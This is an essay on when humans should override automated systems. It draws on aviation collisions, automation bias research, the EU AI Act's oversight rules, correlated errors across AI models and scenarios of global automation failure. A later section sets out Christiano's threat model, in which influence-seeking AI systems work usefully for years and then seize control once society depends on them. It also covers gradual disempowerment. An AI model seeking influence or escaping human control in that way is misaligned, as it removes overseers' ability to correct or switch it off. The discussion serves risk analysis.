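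Either order would have worked alone. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet, so if either had stayed level, they would have passed with roughly that much vertical distance between them. The BFU likewise concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if the devices had not reacted. The danger came from combining two individually correct commands, much as in the software accidents Leveson described.

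The device could reverse its instructions if the first ones were not working, but the designers had set strict conditions to prevent frequent reversals. For example, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Because both aircraft were descending together, they never met all the conditions. A later version of the software handles this situation better, and Europe has required it on all large airliners since December 2015.

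### The rule on who prevails

The captain had some reason to think the controller's instructions took priority over the device's. His aircraft's manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, and said the device would help if the crew had no link with a controller. But another passage prohibited manoeuvres against the device's orders. The manufacturer's guide called the device a "backup" to air traffic control, and the international rules let pilots use their best judgement. Russia did not require the device on domestic flights, and the crew had never practised with it in a simulator.

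Three months after the collision, BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow the device even if a controller said otherwise. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre against the device's instructions. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, now also gives the device priority over the controller, according to Code7700, a website for pilots. The rule allows an exception when obeying the device would endanger the aircraft, for instance by flying it into the ground.

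ICAO could have clarified the rule earlier. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend although their collision-avoidance device had told them to climb. The pilots escaped with a violent last-moment manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

### When an override is likely to help

The most obvious difference between the two cases is time. Petrov had several minutes, and radar could soon have shown whether he was wrong. The Tupolev's captain had 36 seconds after the device's first instruction, and most of them had passed before his copilot raised the matter again.

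Petrov also had independent information, because he knew how an American attack would probably look and had reason to doubt the new satellites. The captain could see a light in the dark, but he couldn't judge from it whether the Boeing would pass above or below him. His other source was a controller working from delayed radar pictures who didn't know what instructions the devices had given. The captain's device was in contact with the Boeing's, so its instructions were based on better information than either man had.

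The clarity of the rules also mattered. Petrov's job was to check the warning, whereas the captain had received two orders and contradictory guidance about which to obey. Even a good pilot could not have resolved the conflict by judgement alone, because his safety depended on what another crew was doing. If each crew decides for itself, both may descend. A rule that everyone follows can therefore be safer than individual judgement, even if a particular pilot could sometimes do better without it.

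However, such cases are a poor guide to how often overrides succeed. When a collision-avoidance device works, nobody writes a long investigation report. Successful human rescues also go unrecorded if they look like routine work, although a few become famous. Petrov's decision did not become public until the 1990s. The day before the Lion Air crash of 2018, a third pilot saved the same aircraft from MCAS, but the maintenance log did not mention what had fixed the problem.

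Suppose devices prevent 50 collisions in a decade, while crews who overrule a device prevent two and cause one. The accident files would contain only the collision that happened, so a reader could learn almost nothing from them about the 52 that were prevented. To compare people and automation fairly, investigators would need records of every alarm and every override, including those that ended well.

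### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a person who keeps the power to override may be unable to use it well. Her main examples were chemical plants, steel mills and aircraft. She argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be the hardest, and they may not fit together into a sensible job.

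The operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that the next generation would not have had that opportunity.

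An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Someone who controls it all day has one, but someone who has only been monitoring it must build one when they suddenly have to step in. Usually something has already gone wrong by then, so they need more skill than before and have less time to think. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault until it no longer can, which hides the early signs.

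Monitoring is difficult because people cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Designers add alarms to help, but someone then has to notice if the alarms fail. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio did not notice when theirs failed in 2003. Bainbridge's deeper concern was that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator may have no way of judging whether a particular decision is right.

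She recommended regular practice at manual control, and simulators where that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has imagined, so operators should also learn general methods for solving problems. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore require the greatest investment in training, which would reduce the saving that made automation attractive.

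### Evidence on attention and automation bias

Laboratory studies had already supported Bainbridge's claim about attention. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had fully reliable instruments, and some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. Students also often followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though the instruments contradicted it. The students were not professionals, and a mistake in the simulator could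 not kill anyone, so the percentages may not apply to real cockpits.

Professionals show the same tendency, though experience helps. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside ratings, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. A real system would be wrong less often, but the results are a reason to worry about laws that rely on a doctor to catch its mistakes.

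Although the Tupolev captain rejected the automatic instruction, he too deferred to a source he trusted and gave too little weight to evidence against it. People would still tend to do this if the automation were removed.

### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen. Doctors then examined patients with or without it, at random. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the results in August 2025 (journal's summary in Medical Brief).

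Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the AI system's introduction. Scimex reports 795 before and 648 after, performed by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The Decoder reports that the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A simple calculation from these figures gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

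The fall could matter to patients. A large American study in 2014 found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer in the years after the examination. If the relationship is causal, a six-point fall would raise that risk by about 20%.

But the Polish study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because the doctors' work changed in other ways too. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without it, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed.

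The researchers were also surprised that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. This can happen by chance, because an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The study covered only about three months with the system, so if the doctors did lose skill, they lost it surprisingly quickly. A stronger follow-up would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without it.

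Research on pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without the map display and recognising a failed instrument. A person needs these mental skills to know that an override is necessary.

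Automation can still be worthwhile when it erodes people's skill. Suppose detection rises by six points when an AI system is available but, because of lost skill, falls by six points when it is not. The average detection rate still rises if the system is available more than half the time. The lost skill becomes a serious problem when the system fails at many hospitals at once, or when it is running but wrong. Regular work without AI would help prepare for both, and The Decoder lists it among the safeguards experts recommend.

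### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law makes human oversight a duty for many AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build in suitable measures or tell the organisation using the system what to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

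- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from a distance, Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

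The high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is a system that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident. An AI agent that repairs a cloud service is harder to classify, because keeping a service running is not necessarily a safety function. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

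These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Article 14 would have applied to few of the failures described so far, even if they had all happened in Europe after 2027. The Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as the British flight-plan software or Knight Capital's order router. Aircraft and cars mostly come under their own safety laws. The article also requires that people be able to override a system but does not specify when they should, which was what mattered in the Überlingen collision.

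### Whether oversight rules work

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight. He argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect, because they fail to notice an algorithm's errors and often make its decisions worse when they intervene. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green therefore wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

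One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns routine decisions, such as whether to grant bail, where frequent overrides lower accuracy. It is less relevant to whether someone can stop a system that is obviously damaging a power grid. Article 14 also requires effective oversight and names automation bias. A regulator could read this as requiring proof that oversight works, although the article doesn't explicitly require a provider to test whether overseers catch errors.

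In 2024 Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues proposed that effective oversight requires an overseer who has the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and suitable intentions. By this standard, Petrov had good information but limited power to affect the outcome. The Tupolev's captain had full power, but he was poorly informed. The legal scholar Johann Laux has suggested that institutions should distrust the overseers too and check their work.

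These replies show how a law could meet Green's objection more than they refute it. An operator could insert simulated faults at unannounced times and record how many the staff catch and how quickly. If they catch one in five, the organisation should not count their presence as a major protection. These drills would test only faults that somebody had thought of, but they would show whether the staff can step in at all.

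### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also determine who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a reading that was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish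 does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they received more of the blame than their limited control justified.

Her article opens with an Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the company's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had neglected the kind of duty that Bainbridge had said people perform badly. If prosecutors and the public blame the operator, the company's share of the loss (*b* in the inequality used for Boeing) shrinks, and the company has less reason to build a safer system.

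The aftermath of Überlingen partly contradicts Elish. BFU listed as one cause that managers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, tolerated single-controller shifts. Its report criticised Skyguide more than any other organisation, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. But by then a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had killed the controller on duty that night.

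Legislators can also decide in advance who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself, and makes a company responsible instead. The protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and they do not respond in time. How fair that is depends on how much warning the car gives and whether someone who has not been driving can realistically act on it.

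## Could many such failures add up to a global catastrophe?

None of the failures described so far is known to have killed more than 346 people, the toll of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A disaster that killed a million would be almost 3,000 times as deadly. Nobody has seen automation cause a disaster that large, so the evidence consists of scenarios, and measurements that make some steps in those scenarios more or less plausible.

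In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between catastrophes that civilisation could recover from and permanent ones. They count three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse that survivors can never reverse, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They add that a slow recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible.

### Christiano's account

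Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes the best-known scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). In what he calls a correlated automation failure, many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover.

In his account, developers train models by keeping whichever version scores best. A model that seeks influence would score well, because people give more responsibility to models that do good work. Such models might work usefully in companies, police forces and governments for years. A few would fail badly, such as an automated company that runs off with the money. If people dealt well with these small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that warned them of something worse.

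Eventually society would depend on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. From then on, the systems would have more to gain from taking control than from cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would probably set off the failure. A few systems would respond badly, creating even stranger conditions that the others had not been trained to handle. Those systems would then fail too, and frightened people would make matters worse.

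This account assumes AI systems that seek influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce them by default, though he did not know how often. The assumption explains why systems in different sectors would turn against people at about the same time, and why people could not repair the damage. Christiano considered the aftermath the key difference from what Perrow called "normal accidents", because people would be left with powerful systems they probably could not get rid of.

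### The same failure without influence-seeking

Without that assumption, the systems could fail together because their designs all omit the same thing, and recovery could fail because too few people can do the work by hand.

Suppose that hospitals, food distributors, banks and power companies in most countries schedule their work with agents built on the same AI model. A solar storm disturbs the satellite signals that many computers use to set their clocks, and some clocks jump forward by a month. Nobody trained or tested the agents for this. They are only trying to finish their tasks, but they treat current orders as out of date and cancel them. The backup agents use the same model, so they cancel the orders too, and the companies no longer employ anyone who knows how to place them by telephone.

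Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that several services can fail. In a common-cause failure, which they call common-mode, the services fail from a shared cause and would do so even if they had no contact with one another. In propagation, one service fails because it depends on another, as mobile phones do when their masts lose power. Both can happen in the same crisis, but they need different remedies. A hospital may be protected from a flaw in its scheduling software by having a second supplier, but it needs a generator to cope with a power cut.

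### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. Its program, called a sensor, runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new kinds of attack.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch between the program that checked new files before release, which was written for 21 pieces of information, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never read it. The new file required a particular value, so the sensor read past the end of its 20-item list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had no test for this case, and files using the same feature had worked since its release in February, according to the company's *Executive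 Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024). The crashes still grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from health care and banking (Insurance Journal, 2024). The disruption spread this widely because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

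CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer stay on long enough to receive the correction. According to GeekWire, the repair involved starting the computer in safe mode and deleting the file. If each repair had taken 15 minutes, fixing all 8.5 million machines would have required about 27,000 people working eight hours a day for ten days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

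The machines were undamaged, and their owners still had staff who could repair them by hand. The flaw in the sensor was older than the update, but only the new file triggered it, so removing that file was enough to get the machines working again. In the solar-storm example, engineers would have no such file to remove, and going back to last month's version of the model wouldn't help because it would contain the same omission.

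### How alike AI models' mistakes are

An organisation might try to avoid a common-cause failure by using models from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed 60% of the time. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

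These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. People who write exam questions choose tempting wrong answers, so human candidates would also pick the same wrong answers more often than chance. Some of the official answers are also wrong, and two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same mistake. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that over 6% of the questions in the original version of this test contained errors.

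*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong answer, but on other questions they agreed barely more than expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but when one model misjudges an applicant, the others may make the same mistake.

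Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined 15 models by reading their judgements of true and false claims from their internal activity. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With one way of reading the models, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The measured shares were similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, so choosing the second model from another family made little difference.

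The same formula gives a slightly more encouraging result for rare failures. If two models each fail on one input in a million, with a correlation of 0.26, the first term is negligible and both fail on about one input in four million. A second model would therefore prevent about three-quarters of the failures, which is useful but less than a second student program would have prevented in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The comparison is rough, because Gorbett and colleagues measured frequent errors, and the correlation for very rare ones could be higher or lower.

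### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can also do harm in ordinary conditions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm that both share. Under two fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can have a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both used their recruiters.

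An invented case with three applicants, two equally good and one bad, shows how this can happen:

| Ranking | Bad applicant first | Bad applicant second | Chance that a firm hires the bad applicant if both use this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recruiters | 10% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Shared algorithm | 6% | 27% | 33% |

The algorithm is better on both counts. But when both firms use it, the firm that hires second must take its second choice. With separate recruiters, the second firm gets a fresh opinion, which often corrects the first. Neither firm gains by being the only one to go back to its recruiter, because that recruiter is less accurate.

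The loss in this example is tiny, but Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied how large such losses can get in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) They proved that firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half the best possible total, provided that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. If sources violate this condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. A design omission can violate the condition because it makes a program wrong in the same way every time the omitted situation occurs. Both results concern firms competing for the same candidates, so they provide little evidence about power grids or hospitals.

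### What would have to go wrong

For a common-cause failure to disrupt most of the world for a long time, four things must hold:

- **Essential services in most countries share an omission.** CrowdStrike's update shows that one supplier can reach many sectors, and the studies of AI models suggest that using several suppliers gives only partial protection.
- **The situation reaches all of them before anyone can react.** A software update can do this within minutes, and market news could do it to trading firms that follow one model. Most unusual situations, such as a flooded road or a strange flight plan, are local.
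- **Engineers cannot quickly undo the fault.** They usually can after a bad update, but an old omission may leave them with no safe version to restore.
- **Too few people can do the work by hand.** British air traffic staff could enter only a small fraction of the usual flight plans in 2023.

Propagation requires different conditions:

- **Each failure causes more than one other, on average, across several kinds of service.** Power grids have passed this point within a region.
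- **The failures cross the gaps between networks.** The Iberian blackout of 2025 did not take down the rest of Europe's grid, and no grid covers the whole world. Cloud services cross oceans more easily, as Amazon's Redshift customers found in October 2025.
- **The failures delay one another's repair.** Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a communications failure that hinders emergency crews and so prolongs itself. Amazon's recovery in October 2025 likewise took far longer than the original repair.
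- **Supplies run out before the repairs are finished.** Spain's operators restored the grid in less than 16 hours, well before most households would have run out of food.

A theoretical result suggests that services that depend on each other can collapse more suddenly than any of them would alone. In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied pairs of random networks in which every node needs a partner in the other network. If nodes have four links on average, a single network falls apart only when about 75% of them fail at random, but a pair collapses when about 39% of the nodes in one network fail. Real services are less fragile than this model, because a telephone mast with a battery can keep working for some hours without its partner.

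Even if all the conditions for either route held, the result would not necessarily be permanent. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would still be able to grow food and repair machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a claim of permanence must also explain why people would not survive or would not rebuild. No such explanation follows from the cases described so far. Those cases make a long and deadly international disruption conceivable, but they are very weak evidence for extinction or a collapse without recovery.

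The probability of the milder disaster is also hard to estimate, because its conditions are related. Suppose each of the four conditions for a common-cause failure has a 10% chance of holding in some future decade. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 1 in 10,000. But the same heavy reliance on one model could spread an omission, leave no alternative to switch to and remove the staff. If the first condition has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 1.25%, which is 125 times higher. Sienicki and Sienicki seem wise to give no probabilities.

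### Past recoveries and disappearing fallbacks

Sceptics can point to quick recoveries from past failures. Automatic processing of British flight plans resumed after six hours, the 2003 blackout lasted at most four days for American customers, and CrowdStrike's customers had nearly all their machines working again in ten days. Organisations keep generators, spare equipment and paper procedures. They also learn from failures: NATS corrected its search, utilities trimmed their trees and changed their relays, and CrowdStrike began staged releases of the kind of file that had caused its failure. On this view, each failure makes another of its kind less likely, so many moderate failures make the system more robust.

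The record of recovery is a strong argument against expecting a catastrophe soon, but like any clean record, it is weaker evidence about very rare events. Even if 300 large failures had all ended within weeks, the rule of three would still allow, at 95% confidence, up to a 1% chance that the next one would last longer. The past recoveries also happened while many people still knew how to do the work, so they are poor evidence about a time when few people do.

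Competition gives companies a reason to drop their fallbacks. Suppose that keeping trained staff in reserve costs a company 2% of its revenue each year. It expects one long failure every 20 years, which without those staff would cost it 20% of a year's revenue, or 1% a year on average. It therefore saves money by letting the staff go, and competitors that keep theirs have higher costs. Customers can go elsewhere if one company fails, but not if all the companies have dropped their reserves and fail together. No company included the resulting loss to customers in its calculation.

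Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation. As AI replaces both, they have less reason to serve people. Companies and countries that keep people in charge at greater cost will tend to lose to those that don't, and those who gain economic power can use it to change the rules in their favour. People could permanently lose their influence even if there is no sudden failure and no AI system plans to take over.

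In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, this is a route to permanent disempowerment that doesn't require a disaster. It also makes a disaster harder to recover from. They note that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue this without data on how fast fallbacks are disappearing.

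Governments can respond by requiring every company to keep a fallback, so that none is at a competitive disadvantage for having one. The SEC's rule on automatic order checks works this way for American brokers. Such requirements are harder to establish internationally, because a country that imposes them may fear falling behind one that does not. Competition also sometimes favours reliability, since customers leave suppliers that fail them. Kulveit and colleagues are persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but it is much less clear how far it will go.

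### How experts rank these risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against it. These five scored highest for severity:

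| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The risks closest to a correlated automation failure are a lack of capability or robustness, harmful interactions between AI agents, and overreliance, and none is in the top five. Overreliance came eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, but twentieth by severity. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

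One of the experts thought that catastrophic outcomes were possible if fragile AI components supported critical infrastructure with no fallback. Another expected millions of agents to form an unplanned system that people would depend on too much to switch off and examine.

Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it caused over a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, but their scale also gave "multiple countries without power" as an example. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal arguably fits that description, and it was over within a day. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, though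 at least one of them counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed some 800 million people.
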